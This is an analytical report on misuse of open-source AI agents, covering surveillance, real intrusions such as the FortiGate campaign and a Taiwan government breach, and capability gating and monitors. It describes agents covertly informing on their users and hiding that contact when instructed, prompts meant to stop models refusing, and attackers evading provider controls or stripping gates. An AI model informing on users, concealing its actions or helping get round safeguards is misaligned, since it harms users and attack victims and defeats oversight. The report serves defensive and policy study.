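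Making the agent a dependable informer cost less than $12. The researchers didn't retrain any model. They had another model revise the agent's standing instructions over a few rounds and tested the changes only with Sonnet 4.6. With the new instructions, nine of the ten models reported 75% to 97% of the 303 scenarios, while GPT 5.4 mini stayed below 20%. Most models reported none of the 27 harmless scenarios, but this is weak evidence that they avoid false reports, because the researchers had used the same scenarios to develop the instructions.

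The user would probably not notice that the agent had emailed a report. In the cases about public dangers, summaries scored at most 1.8 points out of 100 lower when the agent also sent one. All four models that were asked whether they had contacted anyone answered truthfully every time. When their instructions told them to conceal the contact, they admitted it in fewer than 10% of cases.

Provider controls did little to prevent any of this. Seven of the models were hosted, but the researchers describe blocking by only one provider, OpenAI. It affected 35 of the 303 scenarios, for unclear reasons. The researchers also set up Claude Cowork, a commercial assistant, so that it found a student's job offer and told the student's supervisor. An employer who wants to spy on staff can therefore use a hosted product. Self-hosting mainly protects the employer from a provider that later tightens its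 rules or notices the spying.

Jeong and colleagues tested countermeasures in the form of passages that users add to their own requests to mislead the agent. One passage, which presents the documents as fictional, cut the reporting rate to zero in five models, including all three open-weight ones, and to below 10% in two more. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still reported at a substantial rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate barely changed.

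The researchers tried two other tactics on the five models that had kept reporting. Giving the agents false addresses kept about 99% of reports from the intended recipients. Telling them to send every report outside the organisation, to flood the system with noise, ended nearly all internal reports on personal matters, but the agents then sent external reports in 49% to 97% of runs. This seems to leave users worse off, because their private affairs may reach strangers instead of a manager.

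All of these tactics require the user to suspect the agent. The employer can lock the list of recipients and may be able to read the misleading request in the agent's logs. Limiting which files the agent can open would protect the user better, but here the employer controls that access too.

### A monitoring tool apparently built on Llama

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes the clearest documented case of surveillance of the public. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China. Some had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and look for calls to attend protests about human rights in China. According to the pitches, its findings went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were monitoring protests abroad.

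Another account in the group had asked ChatGPT to fix code for what appeared to be the same tool. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, run through Ollama. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on OpenAI models and could not tell whether anyone had put it into use. There is also no evidence that the tool was an agent that chose its own actions. It may have passed posts through a model in a fixed order.

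Axios reports that OpenAI based the bans on a policy against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals. The operators lost help with their code and sales material, but the tool could keep working if it ran on Llama.

Later cases are similar. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" and another who wanted a proposal for tracking Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The tracking system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by people classed as high-risk. Neither user ran the monitoring on ChatGPT. Other users asked ChatGPT who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but it returned only public information, which did not include the answers.

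OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most extensive case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on a campaign against dissidents. The reports described using AI for monitoring and profiling, mainly open-weight models run on the operators' own machines. According to one report, teams in the user's province had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image-recognition model YOLOv8, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Another put the staff in that province alone at 300, so if that figure is right, the campaign still needed a lot of human labour.

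Research on Chinese police publications makes the claim more plausible. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that police were testing DeepSeek's models for analysing video and combining case data. Most of these projects were still pilots, though, and police mainly used the models to draft documents.

### Operators who need not hide

A government or an employer can watch people openly, and perhaps lawfully, whereas someone who runs fake accounts or breaks into a water utility has to conceal it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a list of its AI systems, which includes social media analysis and the processing of tips for the immigration agency ICE, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop reports that a vendor sorts those tips with commercially available language models.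 Listing a system does not establish that its use is legal. STPP (2026), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, argues that ICE and the border agency violate civil rights when they collect and use facial recognition data without reasonable suspicion.

None of these American systems is known to be an open-source agent, but they show the limits of bans and of release norms, which are shared expectations about what developers test or withhold before publishing. A provider may want the government as a customer, and a government that loses one supplier can download a model and hire engineers. A developer who would withhold a tool from criminals may willingly sell it to the police. Privacy and workplace laws are the main restraint on such operators, and some of them can change those laws.

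People may never find out that they are under surveillance. Propaganda has to reach an audience, and an attack on a water utility may interrupt the supply, but a file on a protester can stay secret for years. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from the group Human Rights in China (HRIC) describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they take any public action. Someone stopped at a border because of such a score may not know why.

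The same secrecy can protect people from the state. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) points out that dissidents can use open-weight models without exposing their activity to government-controlled companies. Any measure that made private use of these models visible would also affect dissidents.

The public record of self-hosted surveillance consists of a few cases from OpenAI, with many claims it could not confirm, and some writing by and about the Chinese police. Jeong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no evidence had yet surfaced of assistants informing on their users in real use. The evidence is thin largely because self-hosted use is hard to observe, as it is for propaganda. OpenAI learned of the Llama tool only because somebody asked ChatGPT for help with it. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes the same pattern in other operations,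 whose members typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plans. Nearly all the cases concern China, which may partly reflect where OpenAI looks.

Government use is probably not rare, as OpenAI's cases and the police publications both suggest, but much of it still seems experimental. There is too little evidence on employers and stalkers for even a rough estimate. A stalker who pays a few dollars to identify one account leaves no procurement record, and the victim may learn only that someone has identified them.

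## What have open-source agents done in attacks on infrastructure?

Attackers have used open-source agents in a few real break-ins, the most serious being into government systems in Taiwan in July 2026. No public evidence links an open-source agent to an attack that cut off water or power. Infrastructure here means network equipment, servers and the systems that run physical services. There is better public evidence on these attacks than on surveillance, partly because break-ins leave traces on the victims' machines and partly because several of the attackers left their own files where investigators could read them.

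Free tools have long done much of what the agents do. *Scanners* search the internet for machines of a certain kind and check them for known flaws, and *attack toolkits* bundle programs for exploiting those flaws. But someone still has to know which program to run, interpret the output and try something else when it fails. An agent framework uses a language model for that work. How much this matters depends on how well the model does that work and whether the attack needed it.

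### HexStrike AI

HexStrike AI, a free framework for security testing, appeared in August 2025. It connects language models to more than 150 existing security tools, according to *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2025). Around the same time, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, equipment that many organisations use to give staff remote access to their networks. One was a *zero-day*, a flaw that attackers were exploiting before a fix existed.

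The security company Check Point reports in *Hexstrike-AI* that people on criminal forums were trying to use the framework to exploit new zero-days within hours of its release, and claimed that it cut the time needed from days to under ten minutes.

The evidence that attackers used HexStrike against Citrix NetScaler systems is weak. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes it as screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". People on such forums have reasons to boast, and their claims about speed don't show that they broke into anything. Attackers were exploiting a NetScaler zero-day at the time, but they had already done so without HexStrike.

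The story became exaggerated as others repeated it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. The AI-written summary in the monitor's entry, OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), describes attackers using the framework autonomously and causing "real-world security breaches". The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't represent its official views, but anyone who counts AI attacks from databases like this one will count some forum posts as breaches.

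HexStrike seems to do more than a scanner, which only reports what it finds. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says the framework turns a general instruction to attack a product into a series of specific steps and can carry on after an error. If the framework works as described, it helps people who lack the knowledge to plan those steps themselves, and it shortens the time that owners have to install a fix. Most NetScaler owners installed theirs fairly quickly, so a faster attacker mainly threatens the rest. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* cites figures from the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, showing that 28,000 systems were open to the zero-day in late August and nearly 8,000 a week later.

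A campaign that began to take shape in December 2025 may provide better evidence of real use. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* lists the HexStrike framework among the campaign's tools. This is a second-hand summary, and it doesn't establish what the attacker achieved with HexStrike, which the attacker had stopped using by the time of the main attacks.

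### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, whose investigators found the attacker's plans, source code and victim data on a publicly accessible server.

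The attacker got into the firewalls without exploiting a flaw in them, because their owners had left the management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second factor. The attacker then obtained more passwords and maps of the internal networks from the firewalls' settings. In several organisations, the attacker copied the full database of login credentials and tried to reach the backups, which is often a preparation for ransomware. The victims Ampcus Cyber mentions include a Turkish telecom company and an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region.

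The attacker mostly failed against better-defended systems. The notes on the server record repeated failures on systems whose owners had installed the fixes or closed the necessary connections. The attacker concluded that one victim's important systems were "well-protected". According to AWS, the attacker could follow a plan written by a model but couldn't repair it when conditions differed, and then moved on to an easier target. The figure of 600 is therefore a better measure of how many firewalls had weak passwords than of how dangerous the attacker was.

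AI helped the attacker work at scale. The attacker had programs in several languages for sorting stolen settings, connecting to victims and summarising results, a collection AWS would normally expect from a well-resourced team. The programs were crude and broke in unusual conditions, but they worked. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, one part of the system worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries. The attacker used older open-source tools for scanning and for the work inside the networks. Someone with a scanner and a list of common passwords could have opened the same firewalls, but making use of 600 of them in five weeks would have been much harder without a model to write the software and suggest what to do next.

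AWS attributed none of this to an open-source agent. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic, made that link later in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. It looked up an IP address that Amazon had published and found a CyberStrikeAI banner (the text a program sends to identify itself when someone connects). CyberStrikeAI is a free platform from a developer in China that lets a model direct more than 100 security tools. Traffic records also showed the address communicating with a FortiGate device.

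The attacker had CyberStrikeAI on a server used in the campaign, but what it did there is unknown. Team Cymru last saw it at that server's address on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The attacker had also built a separate program, ARXON, which sent information about victims to AI models and received attack plans back, so CyberStrikeAI may have been central to the campaign or may have been something the attacker tried briefly. The Hacker News's claim that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks" goes beyond this evidence.

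Between 20 January and 26 February, Team Cymru saw the platform on 21 IP addresses, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Only one is known to belong to the FortiGate campaign. The others could belong to criminals, professional testers or curious programmers. Team Cymru forecasts rapid adoption by attackers, but 21 addresses is a small number to base that on. It also suspects that Chinese state hackers may adopt the platform, because the developer submitted it to a project run by a security firm that works for the state. The developer had also advertised an award from a vulnerability database that the Ministry of State Security oversees. This evidence is reason to suspect the developer, but it doesn't show who uses the platform.

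The campaign is a poor example of what happens without a provider, because the attacker used at least two commercial AI services throughout, which CyberInsider names as DeepSeek and Claude. The attacker once gave a model the complete internal map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into the remaining systems. Even that request might have passed for a professional tester's. The providers had some form of controls in place, but these did not prevent the campaign.

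### Agents that choose the next step

Two later cases show much more clearly what open-source agents have done in attacks. Both involved Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose framework developed by Nous Research.

In the first case, a Chinese-speaking attacker ran Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model and gave it orders through Telegram. When told to start a file server, the agent mistakenly shared the attacker's whole home directory with the internet, including target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of its own sessions. The case came to light when researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, read these files.

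In a session from 7 May 2026, the researchers could not recover any human instructions after the initial task. The agent picked a known flaw in one program, found 84 servers running that program and identified only one as vulnerable. The attack failed because of how the owner had set up the server, and the agent judged that the product wasn't worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products by how severe and widespread their flaws were, and chose a different program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100, found three outdated installations, and failed again because the relevant pages required a login. It scanned more than 50 others and found nothing it could use.

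Working manually with conventional tools, the attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The agent did not break into any system, but Palo Alto Networks calls it a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and credits it with doing hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. The first description is generous given that the agent gained no access. The second is hard to reconcile with the roughly 40 addresses the agent probed in its main sample, since an ordinary scanner can check a program's version on 40 machines very quickly.

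However, neither a scanner nor a toolkit would have dropped one flaw, researched others and chosen a better one, which used to require a person. The company is right that the failures were narrow, because the same session would have produced a successful attack if a few owners had been less careful.

This case also provides rare direct evidence of how provider controls affect an attacker. The attacker had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, connecting through an intermediary that made the traffic harder to trace. OpenAI told Palo Alto Networks that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. The attacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service for the autonomous work, probably because it was more permissive. So strict controls at one provider seem to have pushed the attacker to a laxer one, and the attacker did not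 need to host a model.

In the second case, which did real damage, somebody used a group of agents against the government of Taiwan over four days in early July 2026. The Israeli AI company Dream discovered the operation and recovered its files. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* traces the software to two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, to which the operator had added a system for coordinating up to eight agents at once.

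The agents got in through basic weaknesses. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that these included passwords based on employee numbers and systems that returned data without verifying who requested it. The agents also looked for previously unknown flaws, but confirmed none that worked on the live systems. They persisted through twelve waves of attack, ranking the possible routes and searching online for alternatives when one failed. A competent human team could have done the same against defences like these, with more people or more time.

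Accounts differ on how much the agents did on their own. Dream presents the operation as autonomous, and the chairman of the Taiwan Network Information Center believes it is the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry describes a "hybrid approach", in which the hackers combined conventional operations with agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry also says that the affected bodies successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Dream has an interest in making the attack sound dramatic, and the ministry in playing it down. But they agree on the important point, that the attackers used open-source agents and got in, and a government's confirmation of that is far better evidence than a banner or a forum post.

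The model behind the agents is unknown, according to the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. If it ran on the attackers' own hardware, this would be the first serious break-in by a fully self-hosted agent. If a provider hosted the model, that provider processed four days of attacks on a government and either missed them or has not disclosed them.

### An agent that runs on stolen computing power

An attacker can also avoid provider controls by using someone else's model. Criminals were already reselling access to exposed model servers like those SentinelLABS and Censys counted. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that uses a hijacked model to plan attacks.

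Symantec caught one such operation with a *honeypot*, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the operators mistook the decoy for a live model and sent it their complete working instructions. These told the model to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The instructions allowed it up to 100,000 steps without human approval and described about 74 tools, some of them for controlling a network of infected machines.

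The recorded instructions are strong evidence of what the operators wanted, but they don't show what the operators achieved, because the decoy carried out none of them and Symantec has named no victims. The prompt sets a limit of 100,000 steps, but many exposed servers run small models, which may lose track of a complicated task long before that. There is also no sign that the agent itself is open source, although it clearly depends on other people's self-hosted models.

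The aims are familiar, since criminals have spread mining software with simple automated programs for years. Unlike those programs, which follow a fixed script, a model can react to what it finds on each machine. Every step a model takes costs money, which would normally make an agent a poor way to earn small sums from mining, but attackers avoid that expense if they run the model on stolen computing power.

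The operators also gain anonymity, and a ban would hardly affect them. Some of the services they look for are gateways to a company's paid account with a provider, rather than self-hosted models. The provider's filters still apply to requests sent through these gateways, and the operators' instructions contained passages meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. But if the provider noticed and closed the account, the company would lose its service and the operators would move on to another gateway.

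The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most only probed for open models, tried stolen account keys or looked for exposed settings, so the total doesn't measure how widely this agent has spread. But it does show that many machines, and possibly many people, are looking for models to use without paying.

### Water, power and industrial control

Break-ins become physically dangerous when they reach *programmable logic controllers*, the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and turbines. Attackers repeatedly targeted such equipment in 2026, in some cases using AI. None of these incidents has been publicly tied to an open-source agent.

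In the best-documented case, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026, as part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker relied on Claude to plan and to build tools, and on OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data.

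While surveying the network, Claude found a server that connected the office systems to the industrial ones. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it, but Claude identified what the server was for, classed it as a valuable target and tried many times to guess its password. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

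A scanner would also have found that server, but as one entry in a long list, and this attacker would probably have passed over it. Dragos concludes that AI makes industrial systems more visible to intruders who are already inside the office network but gives them no new method of attack. Google's John Hultquist says industrial systems used to be somewhat safe because so few people understood them, and that an agent can now supply that knowledge, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade report on warnings from that summer's security conferences.

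In August the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers in the United States. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that unidentified hackers were searching for controllers open to the internet and using AI to develop attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies describe reconnaissance and preparation. No one can tell from a finished script alone whether its author used a chatbot, a provider's coding tool or a model running on their own computer, so an open-source agent could have been involved without anyone knowing.

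The most serious physical effect was in Britain, where a power plant shut down for four days in July after Iranian hackers broke in. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes Iranian hackers' use of AI as suspected, and names no agent. In the United States, attackers hit the water systems of dozens of small towns. Most of those systems had controllers directly on the internet with default or weak passwords, so the attackers had little need for AI, and CBINEWS notes that there is no evidence they used it.

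The Taiwan operation comes closest to linking an open-source agent with the energy supply, but accounts of how far it got differ. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Exploring ChatGPT says the agents only extended their reconnaissance towards them. Even if the agents got in, the nuclear safety agency is a regulator and doesn't run reactors, and access to an energy company's email or files doesn't by itself give control of its turbines. CBINEWS, which also says the agents got in, reports stolen data and credentials.

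Tests suggest the gap could narrow. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help develop attacks on controllers of a kind that water utilities use. Further research in October found models improving at hacking power and water systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). University of Toronto researchers built a worm, a program that spreads by itself, around an open-weight model from 2025, CBINEWS reports. The worm found known flaws and bad settings in a test copy of a company network and moved from machine to machine, adapting as it went.

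That network was not a water plant's, and a controlled test is easier than attacking a real utility, where staff may notice. But in Monterrey, Claude mostly supplied general knowledge about industrial software and read through a network survey. An open-weight model may well be able to do both.

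## Can an open-source agent tool restrict what it is used for?

An open-source agent tool can restrict people who accept its restrictions, and it can deter some attackers who lack the skill to change it. It cannot restrict someone who edits the source code to remove the restrictions, or anyone who downloads a copy edited that way. The operator of the Taiwan attack had added a coordination system to Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and removing a restriction would probably have been easier.

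### Protecting the operator or restraining the operator

An agent's operator is whoever sets it up and decides what it is for. Most guardrails in agent frameworks protect the operator from the agent. A *sandbox* confines the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer to limit the damage from its mistakes. A permission prompt makes the agent wait for approval before a risky step. *Least privilege* gives the agent only the access its task requires, and an action log records what it did. These controls help against errors and against *prompt injection*, in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for the operator's. But the operator chooses the settings, and an operator who wants to break into a stranger's website will choose settings that allow it.

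The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, recommends all of these controls in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It also distinguishes agent security in this sense from the risk of malicious actors using agents for attacks. Products that advertise "safety" can blur that distinction. For instance, Help Net Security's *Superagent* describes an open-source framework with a "Safety Agent" that checks each action and can block, change or log it. The developers and security teams who run the framework write the rules, so someone who runs it alone writes their own.

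In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) compare ways for an organisation to govern its own agents: written instructions, access control, checks inside the agent, content filters and human approval. They warn that an agent able to write code could bypass checks that run inside its own process. A person who owns the machine could bypass those checks even more easily.

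*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proposes a much stricter design. The operator writes a contract that lists the permitted targets, kinds of action, number of requests and recipients of the results. A separate program, the monitor, checks every action against the contract before it happens. In the paper's example, the contract lets a firm test the subdomains of example.com with up to 10,000 read-only web requests. When a redirect leads the agent to a similar-looking domain outside the contract, the monitor blocks the next request. It also blocks the agent from following hidden instructions on the target to send its findings to a stranger's server.

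David and colleagues prove that the monitor enforces the contract whatever the model does, provided every action passes through the monitor. They assume that the model is untrusted and the operator is in charge, so an attacker operating the agent could name a victim's domain in the contract, and the monitor would keep the agent on that domain. They also acknowledge that the monitor cannot observe intent, because a well-meant run and a malicious one can consist of identical actions.

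An open-source agent tool can restrict its users when someone else runs it. If a company installs the agent on its own servers and locks the list of allowed targets, an employee who can only type requests cannot change the list. Someone who runs the agent on their own machine can change it, so whether the restriction works depends less on the code than on whether the user controls the machine.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that dual-use risk is a problem of permissions in the software around the model and no reason to weaken models, since defenders need capable ones to find flaws and test fixes. That is a fair point about defenders, but it overlooks operators who grant permissions for a bad purpose. Permissions can only contain an agent that goes astray. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to addressing this problem. It argues that providers of general-purpose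 models have far greater leverage over misuse than the people who deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability and who gets it.

### Ways to gate a function

The main way a tool can try to restrict its operator is *capability gating*, which makes a dangerous function available only after a condition is met. Researchers who build attacking agents often call for something like it. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) holds that any release of such agents requires strict access control, and *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) proposes hard-coded limits that nobody can violate. Both demands make sense inside a laboratory, but once the source code is public, anyone can edit it to remove a hard-coded limit.

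A developer can leave a function out of a tool. Anyone who wants it must then write it, which takes more work than switching it on. This works best in a narrow tool, because a general agent that can run any command on the operator's computer can also install or write another program that does the missing job. A developer can also build in a prohibition. NeuroSploit, an open-source security-testing agent, forbids commands that would disrupt industrial equipment but still allows the agent to read from it, according to its developer, dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*. This is a sensible precaution when testing a water plant, where an accident could stop the pumps.

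Developers can also ship a function switched off by default. Pentest-AI, another open-source testing agent, has a mode for bug bounties, programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In this mode, the agent does not create accounts on the target or send bursts of simultaneous requests unless the user turns those functions on. If the company's programme bans automated scanners, the user has to type yes before going ahead. Such defaults prevent accidents, but a malicious user can override them in a few seconds.

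The third option is to limit the agent to a declared scope. In its bug-bounty mode, Pentest-AI refuses requests to any address that the user's profile for the programme doesn't list, and it keeps to the rate the programme allows. On the developers' test application, a full scan took 51 minutes at three requests a second and 11 minutes at ten, though the faster scan used an older version of the tool. The slow scan still found every serious flaw that the fast one did. The mode therefore helps protect the target with little drawback for the user, but the user writes the profile and can also run the tool without that mode.

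NeuroSploit's version is harder to bypass by accident. The client who owns the systems issues a signed file, called a grant, that names the permitted machines, the riskiest permitted kind of action and an expiry date. The agent checks the signature and can narrow the scope while it works but never widen it. Dos Santos tested six cases. The program accepted a valid grant, refused one that had been altered and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and dropped an extra machine that the grant did not cover. In the sixth case, the program scanned a main target that was outside the grant.

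dos Santos reports that failure openly and calls it the first thing to fix. The signature has a further weakness, because client and operator share one secret key, so an operator who holds it could sign a grant alone. dos Santos recommends a scheme in which only the client can sign. Even that would bind only an operator who leaves the checking code as it is. In the published descriptions of four comparable systems, he found no claim of any enforced scope at all. He is comparing them with his own product, and a missing claim doesn't prove a missing feature, but it does suggest that few developers see this as their job.

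### How domain proof works

A declared scope depends on the user's word. *Domain proof* replaces it with evidence that the user controls the target. It relies on the fact that only someone with administrative access can change certain things about a website. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* documents the procedure for a hosted testing agent:

1. The customer enters the domain to test, such as example.com, and chooses a method of proof.
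2. The service generates a random code for that domain.
3. The customer publishes the code, either in the domain's DNS records (the public directory entries that tell computers where to find the site) or in a file at a fixed address on the web server.
4. The customer asks for verification, and the service looks up the record or requests the file.
5. If the code matches, the agent may test that domain and all its subdomains.

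An outsider who wants to attack the site normally cannot complete step three. But the procedure proves control, so someone who has already broken into the web server could place the file there. Controlling a domain also doesn't mean owning every machine behind it. David and colleagues give the example of a subdomain that leads to another company's servers.

Requiring users to prove they control a domain also blocks honest people, such as a consultant who has written permission to test a client's site but no access to its domain records. In these cases, AWS customers open a support request explaining why they are authorised, and staff decide. A volunteer project usually can't pay people to review such requests.

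Other hosted services also use proof that a customer controls a domain. Aikido's *Preparing for a Pentest* says the company requires this proof "to prevent abuse". Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* says customers can run only superficial scans until they have proved control. This lets new customers see how the product works while limiting what strangers can learn about someone else's site.

Strix and Pensar each offer a hosted service and an open-source tool, but they require proof of domain control only for the hosted service. Strix's *Create a scan* says the hosted service takes verified domains as targets, and its *Verify a domain* lists several ways to prove control, including email. Strix's free tool runs on any address the user types and works with local models. It has a sandbox, which protects the user, and a written warning to test only systems the user owns or has permission to test.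 Pensar's *Adding domains* explains that verification protects other organisations from unwanted tests, while Pensar's open-source tool asks users to agree that they will test only authorised systems.

The companies have a decent reason for relying on a written warning instead of checking that users control their targets. A hosted service stores the record of whether someone has proved control on the company's server, while a self-hosted tool stores it on the user's computer, in a program the user can rewrite. A check there would annoy every consultant and stop few determined attackers. A written warning mainly puts the responsibility on the user. An earlier release of pentest-ai stated that anyone who ran it thereby accepted its policy, and that misuse was the user's "sole responsibility".

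Proof of domain control has no obvious counterpart for propaganda, since nobody can prove that they control an audience. A surveillance tool that identifies the person behind an account could use a partial counterpart by first requiring the user to post a code from that account. This would limit the tool to people checking their own exposure, so a stalker couldn't use it, but a police force wouldn't accept the restriction and would use a different tool.

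### When a gate deters anyone

A rational misuser compares the trouble of getting round a gate with the benefit of doing so. Let *T* be what the misuser expects to gain with the gated tool, *N* the gain from the next best option, and *c* the cost of getting round the gate. All three include time and risk as well as money. The gate keeps the misuser away from the tool only if

*c* > *T* − *N*.

The right-hand side, the tool's advantage, can be large. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 60 of 113 systems in the research literature had offensive or dual-use capabilities, and that much of the ability came from the framework rather than the model. When researchers removed the part of one system that coordinates several agents, its success rate on the first attempt fell by a factor of 13. In another study the survey cites, models often refused attack tasks when asked directly but carried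 them out inside a framework. An attacker with a good model can therefore still benefit from a good tool.

Deterrence is also weaker than prevention, because a misuser who gives up on the gated tool still gains *N* from the next best option. If an equally good tool without a gate exists, *T* − *N* is zero, and the slightest inconvenience will make the misuser switch to that tool, which protects nobody. People make the same comparison when they ask about a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond existing tools.

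The easiest way around the gate determines the cost *c*. For the first person, that means editing the program. If that person publishes the result as a *fork*, a modified copy of the project, everyone else can download it, and *c* falls to almost nothing for them. It doesn't reach zero, because a fork from a stranger may contain malware and will become outdated unless somebody maintains it. In the long run, then, the gate stays strong only until someone with the necessary skill is willing to publish a fork without it. That person need not be a criminal. A consultant who is tired of failing domain checks has a good reason to do it. The more a gate gets in the way of honest users, the sooner someone will publish such a fork.

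Copies of an open-source tool spread quickly even when there is no restriction to remove. Strix's open tool, for example, has no domain check. University of Nebraska Omaha's *Strix review* dates its release to August 2025, under a licence that permits modified versions. By mid-2026 it had 2,105 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. Most are probably routine copies by people who wanted to save the code or suggest a change, but if the maintainers added a check tomorrow, those copies would still lack it.

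### Three users and one gate

Suppose a free security-testing agent requires users to prove they control a website's domain before it attacks the site. The amounts below are invented for illustration, and each combines time, money and risk.

| User | Tool's advantage over the next best option | Cost of getting round the gate alone | Cost once someone has published an ungated fork | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
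| Careless employee | $100 | $1,200 | $1,010 | Stopped in both cases |
| Unskilled attacker | $400 | $1,000 | $10 | Stopped until the fork appears |
| Skilled team | $500 | $50 | $10 | Never stopped |

The employee wants to test a supplier's website and has not thought about permission. Most of the cost, $1,000 in both columns, is the risk of discipline for knowingly evading a check, and a fork doesn't reduce that risk. But the employee would probably never make the calculation. They would learn from the refusal that they need permission, then ask for it or drop the idea. Gates are good at preventing accidents of this kind, which may be far more common than attacks.

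The unskilled attacker cannot program, so they would have to learn how or pay someone to remove the gate. Until a fork without the gate exists, this attacker uses an ordinary scanner instead, and the gate prevents whatever extra harm the agent tool would have allowed. Once the fork exists, the gate no longer reduces the harm this attacker can do. The skilled team can change the code in about an hour, so the gate barely slows them.

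The unskilled attacker's $1,000 is the most doubtful figure, because AI models can now make small changes to a program for people who don't understand it. Someone like the FortiGate attacker, who had models write working software, might spend closer to $30 to remove a gate, which would then fail before anyone published a fork. The figures in the advantage column are also uncertain, and they will shrink as more free tools without gates appear.

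No published study appears to have measured whether gating reduces misuse of an open-source agent tool. The six cases from dos Santos test whether one gate opens and closes correctly, not whether it deters anyone. Maintainers can't easily find out, because a self-hosted tool need not report anything to them. Pentest-AI, for example, collects anonymous usage counts only from users who opt in, and attackers presumably don't. Researchers could count how often gated and ungated tools appear on servers used in attacks, as Team Cymru did for CyberStrikeAI, but an attacker who removes a gate can also change the banner that identifies the program.

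### Keeping a component on the server

A restriction is much harder to remove if the dangerous part of the tool never reaches the user's computer. A maintainer could publish most of an agent but keep one component, such as the one that writes attack code, on a private server. The published program would send requests to that server, which would answer only vetted accounts. Editing the program wouldn't give an attacker the missing component.

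This arrangement makes the maintainer a provider, with the usual provider controls and the ability to require domain proof in a way that users cannot edit out. It stops the unskilled attacker even after somebody publishes a fork, and it may require real effort from the skilled team. It also has the usual faults of provider controls, since attackers can steal or borrow a vetted account and the maintainer may wrongly turn honest people away. A student, or a tester in a country whose documents the maintainer cannot check, might be among the first to lose access.

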